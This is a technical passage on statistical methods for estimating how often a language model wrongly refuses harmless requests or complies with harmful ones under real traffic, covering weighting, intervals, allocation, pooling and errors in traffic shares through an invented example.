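The second term uses the weighted test results to correct the predictions. In category B, the true refusal rate is 26%. Suppose the predictor is right about processes (2%) but predicts 25% for medicine, when the true rate is 32%. The average prediction over real requests in B is then 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 25% = 20.4%. On the 100 medical test prompts, the model refused seven more than predicted. Each of those prompts has a weight of 4 (80% of real requests divided by 20% of test prompts), so the correction is 7 × 4 / 500 = 5.6 points, which brings the estimate to exactly 26%.

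If the weights were wrong but the predictions were right, the second term would be zero on average and the estimate would again be 26%. If the tester used the flawed predictions and gave every prompt a weight of 1, the estimate would be 21.8%. The method is called doubly robust because it needs only one of its two parts to be right. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two errors.

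Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on ratings of chatbot conversations in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. One experiment, on safety, used DICES, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a conversation is from 1 to 4. Guerdan and colleagues simulated a shift from conversations with one type of harm to more complex ones with several, changed the mix of raters, and let some raters drop out. They then used each method to estimate the average rating after the shift.

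| Method, on DICES | Average error | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0.17 | 7% |
| Doubly robust, usual weights | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone did worse than no weighting. It did even worse in an experiment where GPT-5 rated helpfulness from 1 to 100. The average error was 25.5 points with weighting and 1.3 without. Guerdan and colleagues used the plain estimator, which can be far off when the weights do not average to 1, so self-normalising would probably have removed some of the error.

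The best method avoided dividing one estimated probability by another. It learned the weights directly by choosing the function b(z) that minimises

(average of b² over the test) − 2 × (average of b over traffic).

For any single prompt, the objective t(z)b² − 2d(z)b is lowest when b = d(z)/t(z). Guerdan and colleagues used a slightly longer version that also corrects for raters who drop out.

These results are encouraging for safety testing but indirect, because they concern how harmful people find a conversation rather than how often a model refuses. Even the best intervals on DICES contained the true value only 86% of the time, short of the intended 95%.

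### Using cheap labels to sharpen a weighted rate

Large weights are less of a problem if the tester can label more prompts, but careful human labels are expensive. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine a few reliable labels with cheap signals available for every prompt, such as scores from a language model acting as a judge. Their paper, from August 2026, includes a version for deployment-weighted scores:

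weighted mean of reliable labels − b × (weighted mean of cheap signal on the labelled prompts − its weighted mean on all prompts).

All the means are self-normalised. Suppose people label 200 prompts and find a weighted refusal rate of 1.4%. An automatic grader finds 1.6% on the same prompts but 1.2% on the full test of 2,000. The labelled prompts seem to contain slightly too many refusals, so with b = 0.8 the estimate falls to 1.4% − 0.8 × 0.4% = 1.08%. In a large sample, a biased grader doesn't bias the estimate, because its errors affect both of its means in the same way.

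With the best choice of b, the large-sample variance shrinks by a factor of

1 − (1 − f)ρ²,

where f is the fraction of prompts with reliable labels and ρ² measures how well the cheap signals explain the weighted outcome. If people label a tenth of the prompts and ρ² is 0.5, the variance falls by 45%. The proof assumes that the tester knows the importance weights exactly and that they have an upper limit.

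Zhang and colleagues present the deployment-weighted version only in theory and do not test it. In their experiments, they estimate how a model's accuracy varies with features such as question difficulty, using eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and factual knowledge. Across three models, their main method cut the mean squared error by an average factor of 5.5 compared with using the reliable labels alone. They tested the method only on capability, not on refusals.

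### Importance sampling over responses

The methods so far weight requests, but researchers also apply importance sampling to the many responses a model could give to a single prompt. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on the thousandth attempt.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

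Sampling thousands of answers per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations. The unsafe version produces harmful answers much more often. They weighted each harmful answer by

(probability under the normal model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

For instance, an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the normal model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe one has a weight of 0.001. The average over the sampled answers estimates the normal model's chance of a harmful answer to that prompt. This estimate usually agreed well with brute-force sampling and needed roughly a tenth as many answers. Unlike the weights for requests, the weights for answers need no classifier, because anyone with access to the model's parameters can calculate both probabilities.

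This safety result gives a rate for each prompt but not how common the prompt is. Calculating a deployment rate means averaging these probabilities over real requests, which still requires importance weights or a sample of traffic. Small changes in wording can also change the rate substantially. Qwen2.5-7B had a harmful response rate of 0.02% for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 45% for a rephrased version. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor estimate for a whole category of request.

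Other work estimates rare failures by sampling prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) draws inputs from a distribution that makes a chosen output more likely, then reweights the results to the original distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from another model's vocabulary and estimate how often they trigger extremely long or repetitive answers. They say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how common these answers are in deployment.

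*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a limited set of test queries to the much larger number seen in deployment, assuming that future queries resemble past ones. Angell and colleagues tried a similar forecast on 7,725 rewritten StrongREJECT requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The forecast was accurate, but they had split the requests at random, so both parts had the same mix.

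## Uncertainty when a category has few test prompts

A post-stratified rate is only as precise as the category rates that go into it. In the invented example, 95% of the weight falls on category A, whose rate comes from a single refusal. Precision depends on how many prompts each category has relative to its share of traffic, so the total number of test prompts is a poor guide to it.

### The variance of a post-stratified rate

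The tester measures each category on separate prompts, so chance errors in one category are independent of those in the others, and their variances add. A rate p measured on n prompts has variance p(1 − p)/n, and multiplying the rate by a weight w multiplies its variance by w². The variance of the post-stratified rate is therefore

Σ wₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ,

and the standard error is its square root. Testers don't know the true rates, so they put in the measured ones. The formula takes the traffic shares as known (the next section deals with errors in them) and treats prompts in the same category as independent.

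For harmful compliance, only C and D contribute:

0.0045² × 0.03 × 0.97/600 + 0.0005² × 0.25 × 0.75/400 = 1.10 × 10⁻⁹.

The estimate of 26 per 100,000 requests has a standard error of 3.3, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 19.5 to 32.5. A tester who drew real requests at random and counted the harmful answers would need about 236,000 requests to get the same precision. The invented test needs only 2,000 prompts because half of them are harmful.

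The estimated rate of wrongful refusals is 550 per 100,000, with a standard error of 198, and category A accounts for 92% of the variance. A random sample of the same size, 2,000 real requests, would have a standard error of about 165, so it would estimate this rate more precisely than the test does.

The table shows how much a single result can move each estimate.

| Category (invented example) | Error counted | Test prompts | Share of requests | Effect of one more error, per 100,000 requests |
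|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary harmless | Wrongful refusal | 500 | 95% | 190 |
| B: harmless but risky-looking | Wrongful refusal | 500 | 4.5% | 9 |
| C: plainly harmful | Harmful compliance | 600 | 0.45% | 0.75 |
| D: harmful, with an attempt to get round the rules | Harmful compliance | 400 | 0.05% | 0.125 |

Category D has the fewest prompts, but its errors hardly affect the total. Category A has 100 more prompts than D but still has far too few, because the number a category needs depends on its weight. The estimate would be 740 if the model had refused two prompts in A, and 360 if it had refused none.

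The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, also goes wrong here. It runs from 163 to 937 wrongful refusals per 100,000. The lower end is too low, because category B alone contributes about 360 and category A cannot contribute less than zero.

### When a category has no failures

If the model had refused nothing in A, the formula would give A a variance of zero, and the standard error of the total would fall from 198 to 55. The estimate would look more than three times as precise because of one fewer refusal. Resampling the results (the bootstrap) doesn't help, since any resample of 500 non-refusals contains only non-refusals.

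A category's true refusal rate can be above zero even if none of its test prompts was refused. If the true rate is p, the chance of no refusals in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule of three sets this chance to 5%, which gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided they had more than 30 patients.

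For category A, the upper limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. Category A alone could therefore produce up to 570 wrongful refusals per 100,000 requests. That is more than the estimate for all categories together (360) and the upper end of the naive interval around it (467).

With one or more failures, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, usually called the exact interval. It contains every true rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower. For one refusal in 500, it runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, so A could contribute anywhere from 5 to 1,050 wrongful refusals per 100,000. For no refusals, its upper limit is 0.74%, a little above the rule of three's limit, because the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. Exact intervals contain the true rate at least as often as stated, but *The cost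 of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that they tend to be quite wide.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found the usual interval erratic even where textbooks call it safe. For small samples, they recommend the Wilson interval, which computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the measured rate, or the Jeffreys interval. The Jeffreys method adds half a refusal and half a non-refusal to the data. After x refusals in n prompts, it represents uncertainty about the refusal rate by a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For one refusal in 500 prompts, the Jeffreys interval is 0.02% to 0.93%.

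In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked such methods on simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and a Bayesian method much like Jeffreys's came close to their target rates even with far fewer questions.

The beta distributions also give an interval for the post-stratified rate. The tester draws a random rate for each category from its distribution, takes the weighted average, repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For wrongful refusals in the original example, this gives roughly 350 to 1,250 per 100,000. Compared with the usual interval, both ends are higher, and the upper end is much further from the estimate.

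### What smoothing adds

The same trick gives a smoothed estimate of the rate, (x + ½)/(n + 1). With no refusals in A, the smoothed rate is 0.1%, and A contributes 95 wrongful refusals per 100,000 instead of none. Another common default adds a whole refusal and a whole non-refusal, which raises A's contribution to 189. The choice between these defaults matters here because A has 95% of the weight, even though both are supposed to add almost no information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out this kind of conflict and argues for using what the analyst already knows.

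A developer usually knows something about the refusal rate before testing. Suppose that earlier models refused about 0.1% of ordinary requests, and the developer counts this history as one refusal in 1,000 prompts. After 500 new prompts without a refusal, the estimate for A is one in 1,500, or 63 per 100,000 requests, and the 95% upper limit falls from 570 to 190 per 100,000. This is reasonable if the new model resembles the old ones. If training made the new model more cautious, including the history will hide part of the change the test was meant to detect, so the developer should also publish the result calculated without the history.

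Upper limits and smoothed estimates both become more inflated when the tester divides a category. Suppose A has five equally common topics, each tested with 100 prompts and no refusals. The rule of three gives each topic a limit of 3%, and the five weighted limits add up to 2,850 per 100,000, five times the limit for A as a whole. For the true total to be that high, the model would have to be near its worst plausible rate in all five topics at once, which is far less likely than 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how pessimism compounds in the same way when analysts combine several such limits. Adding half a refusal to each topic raises A's smoothed contribution from 95 to 470, so if a tester used many small categories, most of the reported refusals could come from smoothing rather than from the test results.

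Drawing each category's rate from a separate beta distribution avoids adding up worst cases, but it doesn't remove the added half-refusals. The tester can fix this by applying the limit to the largest group they can justify treating as one, or by using partial pooling to share information across categories.

### Design effect and effective sample size

Survey statisticians summarise the loss of precision from weighting with the design effect, a term from Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. It is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give an equally precise estimate.

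Kish also gave a shortcut that needs only the weights:

design effect = N × Σ gᵢ² / (Σ gᵢ)²,

where gᵢ is the weight of prompt i and N the number of prompts. The weights in the invented example are 3.8 in A, 0.18 in B, 0.015 in C and 0.0025 in D. They add up to 2,000 and their squares to 7,236, so the design effect is 3.62 and the effective sample size is 553. The 1,500 prompts outside A count for almost nothing.

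That figure understates how precisely the test measures harmful compliance. A random sample of 553 requests would produce 0.14 harmful answers on average, too few to estimate a rate of 26 per 100,000, but the test estimates that rate with a standard error of 3.3 per 100,000. The shortcut assumes that results vary equally in every category and are unrelated to the weights. In a safety test, harmful compliance occurs only in the categories with the smallest weights, and the large weights in A multiply a result that is always zero.

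The full variance formula gives a separate effective sample size for each outcome.

| Outcome (invented example) | Rate per 100,000 | Standard error | Random requests needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any refusal | 1,024 | 198 | 2,600 |
| Wrongful refusal | 550 | 198 | 1,400 |
| Harmful compliance | 26 | 3.3 | 236,000 |

None of these is close to 553. The shortcut is still a quick way to notice that a few prompts carry most of the weight, but a tester should report the effective sample size for a named outcome. The first two rows also call for some caution because they depend on the single refusal in A.

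Ignoring the weights altogether when estimating standard errors can be worse. Gelman reports a simulation based on a New York City survey in which the true standard errors were 2.0 to 2.2 percentage points, but the formula for an unweighted random sample gave 1.2.

### Dividing prompts between categories

For a fixed number of prompts, the variance is smallest when each category's number is proportional to

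wₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)),

its share of traffic times the standard deviation of a single result. This is Neyman allocation, from the same 1934 paper that dropped proportional sampling. Categories get more prompts if they are common or if their results vary a lot.

The invented test has 1,000 harmless prompts, split equally between categories A and B. The best split is proportional to each category's share of requests times its standard deviation, which is 0.95 × 0.0447 = 0.0424 for A and 0.045 × 0.271 = 0.0122 for B. A should therefore get 777 prompts and B the other 223. Even this split only reduces the standard error of the wrongful refusal rate from 198 to 173 per 100,000 requests, because the test has too few harmless prompts.

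The best split also depends on which rate the tester wants to estimate. If the tester divided all 2,000 prompts to best estimate the overall refusal rate, C would get 28 prompts and D only eight, too few for a useful estimate of harmful compliance. Testers who care about both errors should first decide how many harmless and harmful prompts to use, then allocate within each group.

Neyman's formula requires the refusal rates that the test is supposed to measure. A small trial run can supply rough values, but if the model refuses nothing in A during the trial, the formula gives A no further prompts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, faced a similar problem in tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used a smaller model to guess how variable the results would be in each group of questions, and added 0.75 to each guess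 so that no group's allocation would shrink to almost nothing.

A constant that large is better suited to their tests than to this one. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no result is never more than 0.5, so adding 0.75 pushes the allocation towards the traffic shares. In the invented example, it would give A 943 of the harmless prompts and B 57. The standard error would be 213, which is worse than with an equal split. Jeffreys smoothing works better. If the trial run had 100 prompts in each category, with no refusals in A and eight in B, the smoothed rates would give A 842 of the 1,000 prompts. The standard error would then be 176, close to the lowest possible.

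Liu and colleagues also found modest gains from good allocation. On MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions, sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of that of plain random sampling. Their method reduced it to 83.7%, and an ideal allocation based on the true variability reduced it to 82.8%. Across four benchmarks, their method needed 15% to 28% fewer labelled answers than random sampling for the same precision. It worked best with five groups of questions, and worse with two or eight.

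A tester can also adjust the allocation as results come in, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) aims to do. It uses Thompson sampling, in which an algorithm repeatedly draws plausible values for the unknown quantities from their current distributions and acts as if those values were true. A category with few results still has a wide distribution, so it keeps getting some prompts even if the model has not yet failed in that category.

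### Adding prompts or dividing A

The most reliable way to reduce this uncertainty is to test more ordinary requests. Reducing the standard error of wrongful refusals to 55, a tenth of the estimate, would take about 9,900 harmless prompts under Neyman allocation, about 7,700 of them in A. These prompts are easy to collect from logs and don't need an expert to write them, so most of the work is running the model and grading the answers. Even with that many prompts, the tester should expect only about 15 refusals in A. Because real refusals are so rare, a person should check every refusal that an automatic grader reports, plus a sample of the other answers.

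Dividing A by an easily detected warning sign may make better use of a limited number of test prompts. Suppose that 5% of the requests in A contain words such as "kill" or "drug", and that these requests account for 90% of the refusals in A. The model would then refuse 3.6% of them and 0.02% of the other requests in A. The best split of 1,000 harmless prompts would assign 259 to requests with warning words, 383 to the rest of A and 357 to B (the total is 999 because of rounding). The standard error would fall from 173 to 108.

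The standard error of 108 overstates the precision unless the tester already knows that the model almost never refuses requests without warning words. The 383 test prompts of this kind would probably produce no refusals, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.78% on their refusal rate, or about 700 wrongful refusals per 100,000 requests overall. The previous model's logs could show that the rate is lower only for that model.

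### Merging categories

Merging two small categories gives one with more prompts and a steadier rate. But it removes their separate weights, which brings back the error of a mixed category such as B.

Merging categories can cause large errors. If the tester merged A and B, the model's 41 refusals in 1,000 harmless prompts would give a refusal rate of 4.1%, which would then be applied to 99.5% of traffic. That is about 4,080 wrongful refusals per 100,000 requests, more than seven times the correct figure. Merging C and D would raise harmful compliance from 26 to 59. The usual standard error would not reveal the mistake, because the merged categories would still contain plenty of prompts.

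The five topics in category A are better candidates for merging. If the test has them in the same proportions as traffic, merging them lowers the rule-of-three limit from 2,850 back to 570 per 100,000. The tester should decide which topics to merge before seeing the results, because two topics can look alike by chance when each has only a few refusals.

Si, Trangucci and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference*, object that survey analysts often merge cells arbitrarily. Their survey had 2,002 respondents in New York City, but the eight characteristics they wanted to adjust for defined 48,000 combinations. No sensible way of merging these cells would preserve what each characteristic contributes, so they used a regression model.

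### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each category separately and merging them all. It moves each category's rate towards the average of similar categories, and moves it further when the category has few prompts. In the simplest version,

estimate = λ × (the category's own rate) + (1 − λ) × (the average rate), with

λ = n / (n + s²/τ²).

Here n is the number of prompts in the category, s² is the variance of single results within a category, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across categories. If the categories differ a lot, τ is large and each category's estimate stays close to its own observed rate. Gelman gives an equivalent formula for surveys.

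Suppose the tester divides category B into 50 topics with ten prompts each. The average refusal rate is 8%, so s² is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, and the true rates vary between topics with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Then s²/τ² is 29.4 and λ is 10/39.4, or about 0.25. If the model refused three of the ten prompts in a topic, the estimate is

0.254 × 30% + 0.746 × 8% = 13.6%.

Pooling gives a topic with ten prompts and no refusals an estimated refusal rate of 6.0% instead of zero. If a topic had 100 prompts and 30 refusals, λ, the weight on its own refusal rate, would be 0.77 and the estimate would be 25%. Pooling also halves the standard error for a topic with ten prompts and an average refusal rate, from 8.6 percentage points to 4.3.

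Pooling makes sense only between categories that could plausibly have similar rates. Applying the same formula to A and B, with the same s² and τ for both, would pull A's rate from 0.2% to 0.32% and raise its contribution from 190 to about 300 per 100,000. A tester should pool topics within A and within B separately, or model the log-odds of refusal, where rates near zero are further apart.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification does this for many characteristics at once. Earlier, four categories, five languages, three ranges of conversation length and three products made 180 combinations, with about 11 test prompts each. The regression describes the log-odds of refusal in each combination as a sum:

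overall level + category effect + language effect + length effect + product effect.

The model estimates 15 effects instead of 180 separate rates. It shrinks each group of effects towards zero by an amount estimated from the data. The tester then uses the model to predict the refusal rate in all 180 combinations, including any without test prompts, and averages the predictions, weighting each by its combination's share of traffic.

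Pollsters have used the method with samples far less representative than most safety tests. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a team that included Gelman surveyed users of the Xbox games console, 93% of whom were men and 65% of whom were under 30. After the adjustment, the results agreed with those of conventional polls. The adjustment depended on knowing the number of voters in each combination. A safety tester who doesn't know the equivalent numbers for requests has to estimate them, for example by raking.

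The regression also assumes that the effects of characteristics such as topic and language add together. If a model refuses medical questions too often only in Arabic, separate effects for topic and language will spread the excess refusals across all medical questions and all Arabic ones. Adding an effect for each pair of topic and language fixes this but requires estimating many more quantities. Si and colleagues keep such regressions stable by assuming that if a characteristic has little effect by itself, its combinations with other characteristics probably matter little too.

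### When pooling hides a bad category

The most serious objection to pooling in safety testing is that it pulls unusual results toward the average, and those are the results a safety test is meant to find. Suppose the model refused six of the ten prompts in one of B's 50 topics, and its true refusal rate there is 60%. The pooled estimate is 21%. If the topic makes up 0.5% of all requests, the model wrongly refuses 300 requests on that topic per 100,000 requests overall, but the pooled estimate gives 106. In a category of harmful requests, pooling would similarly hide a weakness that attackers could use.

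In *Comment*, a response to Gelman's paper, Pfeffermann (2007) criticises the simple model for treating all cells as equally alike when some are closer to each other than others. The estimate for one age group, for example, should draw more on neighbouring age groups than on distant ones. He also points out that with many cells and very small samples, every estimate ends up close to the common average and the weights become nearly constant. In a safety test, that would move the result back towards the pooled rate that reweighting was meant to replace.

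The model estimates from the data how much to pool, so one topic at 60% among 49 at 8% would raise τ from five points to about seven. That would lift the estimate for the bad topic from 21% to 30%, still only half the true rate. Better information about the topics helps more. If the regression includes the previous model's refusal rate on each topic, it can pull the estimate for a medical topic towards those for other topics that were also difficult, rather than towards the average for all of B. As a topic gets more prompts, its estimate depends more on its own results.

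Pooling is easiest to defend for the total, because it makes the category estimates more accurate on average and the total depends on all of them. That is a weak reason to trust the estimate for any one topic, so the tester should use the pooled rates for the total and check the raw counts for outliers. A topic with a true refusal rate of 8% would produce six or more refusals in ten prompts only about once in 24,000 tests. Even among 50 topics, a count like that is a reason to run more prompts on the topic, whatever the pooled estimate is.

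Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give each prompt its own beta distribution for the chance of a refusal, without pooling data across prompts. They use random draws from these distributions to estimate the average refusal rate, the rate on the prompt the model handles worst, and the number of prompts whose refusal rate is above a chosen threshold. A tester could do the same with categories.

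### Variants of one template

All these calculations treat prompts in a category as independent, but test authors often write a few templates and produce many variants of each, as in AIR-Bench. If the model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse others from the same template, so each new variant adds less information than a new template would.

For templates with m variants each, Kish's design effect is

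1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how similar results from the same template are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. Suppose the 400 prompts in category D come from 40 templates with ten variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 400 prompts are worth about 73 independent ones. The standard error of D's 25% harmful compliance rate rises from 2.2 percentage points to 5.1. Because D has so little weight, the standard error of the total rises only from 3.3 to 4.0 per 100,000.

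The consequences would be much worse in category A. If its 500 prompts came from 50 templates and the model always treated variants alike, a test with no wrongful refusals would provide only 50 independent successes. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 6%, or 5,700 wrongful refusals per 100,000 requests overall.

Results from the test can show how alike the variants are. The usual correction, clustered standard errors, adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error of a category's rate:

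(1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts from the same template, yᵢ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and ȳ is the category's rate. The term is positive when variants tend to get the same result. It is zero when the model refuses nothing, so the correction fails in the same place as the ordinary formula. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when tests were small. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster of questions its own success rate contained the truth about as often as intended at every size they tried.

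Running the same prompt several times also creates clusters. Repeated runs show how much the model's answers to that prompt vary, but not how it would answer other requests. How much they help also depends on the model. When Kher and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, nearly all the prompts had the same refusal behaviour. Choosing which prompts to repeat therefore gave little advantage over repeating them all equally, whereas on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks it saved more than 40% of the runs. For a category like A, where the model refuses one prompt in 500, it is usually better to run 5,000 different requests once each than to run the same 500 ten times each.

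## How errors in the request mix and in grading change the result

In the invented example, errors in the traffic shares or a grader that mislabels responses can move the estimate of harmful compliance by more than the test's margin of error.

### The error from wrong shares

The earlier breakdown of the total error had a term for the request mix,

Σ (vₖ − wₖ)pₖ,

where vₖ is the tester's estimate of the true share wₖ and pₖ is the model's rate in category k. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so any traffic that the tester wrongly adds to some categories is missing from others. The amount is

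misplaced share = ½ Σ |vₖ − wₖ|,

with a half because the sum counts misplaced traffic twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

Moving traffic between two categories changes the estimate only if their rates differ. The worst case moves all of it between the category with the lowest rate and the one with the highest, so

size of the error ≤ misplaced share × (highest rate − lowest rate).

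Suppose category D really makes up 0.25% of the invented traffic, not the 0.05% the tester assumed, and category A is smaller than assumed by the same amount. The misplaced share is 0.2%. The model gives harmful help in 25% of D requests and none of A, so the error is 0.2% × 25%, or 50 per 100,000 requests. The tester reports harmful compliance of 26 per 100,000, when the true figure is 76. The error equals the bound because all of the misplaced traffic belongs in the category with the highest rate but was counted in a category with the lowest.

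The same mistake changes wrongful refusals by only 0.4 per 100,000, because they depend on how harmless traffic divides between A and B. If B made up 9% of traffic instead of 4.5%, and A's share again fell by the same amount, wrongful refusals would rise from 550 to 901 per 100,000, while harmful compliance would stay at 26.

The bound can be much larger than the actual error. The error-prone labeller from the discussion of the request mix put 1.22% of traffic in C and 0.23% in D. A tester who used those shares uncorrected would misplace 1.4% of traffic, and the bound would allow an error of up to 360 per 100,000. The actual error is only 68 per 100,000, because most of the misplaced traffic went to B and C, where the model rarely or never gives harmful help. The bound is most useful when the tester knows roughly how much traffic could be in the wrong category but not which category it should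 be in.

### Chance errors in the shares

The test's standard error for harmful compliance, 3.3 per 100,000, assumes the traffic shares are known, as does the standard formula in Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977).

Uncertainty in the shares is easy to calculate when they come from M independent, correctly labelled requests. Replace each labelled request with the model's rate in its category. The post-stratified rate is the average of those M numbers, so the variance from the shares is

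[Σ wₖpₖ² − (Σ wₖpₖ)²] / M.

With 10,000 labelled requests, this gives a standard error of 5.9 per 100,000 for harmful compliance, compared with 3.3 from the test itself. The sample would contain only about five requests from D, and each adds 2.5 per 100,000 to the estimate. The two errors are independent, so the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.8 per 100,000.

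| Outcome (invented example) | Rate per 100,000 | Standard error from the test | Standard error from the shares | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any refusal | 1,024 | 198 | 69 | 210 |
| Wrongful refusal | 550 | 198 | 16 | 198 |
| Harmful compliance | 26 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

A tester can use such a table to decide where to spend effort. Doubling the number of harmful test prompts would reduce the combined error for harmful compliance from 6.8 to 6.4, while doubling the number of labelled requests would reduce it to 5.3. Labelling more requests would make almost no difference to the error for wrongful refusals.

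Survey statisticians have the same problem when they weight one survey to totals estimated from another. Dever and Valliant note in *General Regression Estimation Adjusted for Undercoverage and Estimated Control Totals* (2016) that many researchers still use formulas that treat these totals as known. They had found in *A comparison of variance estimators for poststratification to estimated control totals* (2010) that such formulas can seriously underestimate the variance. In the invented example, such a formula would give about half the correct standard error.

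### Simulating both sources of error

Simulation gives a better interval than adding and subtracting two standard errors, because when a category has only five requests, its true share could be further above the estimate than below it. The tester can reuse the earlier simulation, which drew each category's rate from a beta distribution, and also draw the traffic shares from a Dirichlet distribution. This extends the beta distribution to more than two categories and produces shares that add up to 100%. If the labelled sample has 9,500 requests in A, 450 in B, 45 in C and five in D, the Dirichlet parameters are those counts plus ½ each.

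For harmful compliance, the interval runs from roughly 16 to 44 per 100,000, compared with 19.5 to 32.5 based on the test alone. Each repetition needs to redraw the shares. *Replication variance estimation after sample-based calibration*, a paper on the survey version of the problem, warns that the variance can be too low if most of the repetitions behind an estimate leave the totals unchanged.

The Dirichlet distribution treats the labelled requests as independent, which they are not when a few heavy users send many of them. In that case, the tester can divide the counts by the design effect before adding the halves. A design effect of 3 would raise the standard error due to the shares from 5.9 to about 10. If the tester estimates the shares by sampling requests by risk score, the requests have unequal weights and the simple counts no longer describe the uncertainty, so the tester should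 resample the weighted data instead.

### When the shares decide which model looks safer

Errors in the shares can also change which of two models appears safer. Model X is the one in the invented example, and model Y is a second invented model that gives harmful help in 1% of C and 40% of D. Y is better than X at declining plainly harmful requests but worse at resisting attempts to get round its rules.

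Y looks clearly worse than X on the test, with a harmful compliance rate of 16.6% compared with 11.8%, but slightly better in the estimated traffic, where Y gives harmful help in 24.5 of every 100,000 requests and X in 26. The order changes because the test has two prompts from D for every three from C, while the estimated traffic has one request from D for every nine from C.

The order depends on D's share of harmful requests, written d. The two models have the same harmful compliance rate when

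3%(1 − d) + 25%d = 1%(1 − d) + 40%d,

which gives d = 2/17, or about 11.8%. The estimate of d is 10%.

| D's share of harmful requests (invented example) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 10% (estimated traffic) | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| 11.8% (break-even) | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| 40% (test mix) | 11.8% | 16.6% |

The traffic sample cannot show which side of the break-even point the true value of d is on. Five of its 50 harmful requests are from D, so the exact 95% interval for d runs from 3.3% to 21.8%. The tester would need to label about 1,100 harmful requests to distinguish 10% from 11.8%, and finding that many by random sampling would take about 220,000 requests. The total amount of harmful traffic doesn't affect the order of the two models, because it scales both models' rates by the same factor.

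This break-even calculation should be standard whenever someone uses reweighted results to rank models. It is unnecessary if one model has a lower rate in every category, because then no set of shares can reverse the order.

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare X and Y because both estimates use the same shares. If the sample contains too many requests from D, both estimates are too high. The standard error from the shares is 5.9 per 100,000 for X and 9.0 for Y, but only 3.6 for the difference between them. A simulation should therefore apply each draw of the shares to both models and record the difference.

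Testing both models on the same prompts helps in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues point out that estimating the gap between two models directly can be more precise than subtracting two separate estimates. The test would contribute a standard error of 4.0 to the difference if X and Y failed on unrelated prompts, and 2.7 if their failures overlapped as much as possible. Even with maximum overlap, the combined standard error would be 4.5, three times the estimated difference of 1.5.

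### The worst case over a plausible range

Standard errors account only for chance variation, not for traffic data that came from the wrong product, month or country. The share of flagged messages differed almost fortyfold between the public chat collections compared earlier, and no formula based on the size of one collection would reveal that difference. A tester can choose a plausible range for each request type's share of traffic and calculate the highest and lowest results those ranges allow.

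Suppose the tester decides that C could make up 0.3% to 0.7% of traffic and D 0.02% to 0.15%. Harmful compliance for X then ranges from 14 per 100,000, when both shares are at their minimum, to 58.5, when both are at their maximum. The comparison between models most favors Y when C is at its maximum and D at its minimum, where Y's rate is 11 per 100,000 lower than X's. It least favors Y in the opposite case, where Y's rate is 16.5 per 100,000 higher. Because either model could be better within these ranges, the tester should report their order as unresolved.

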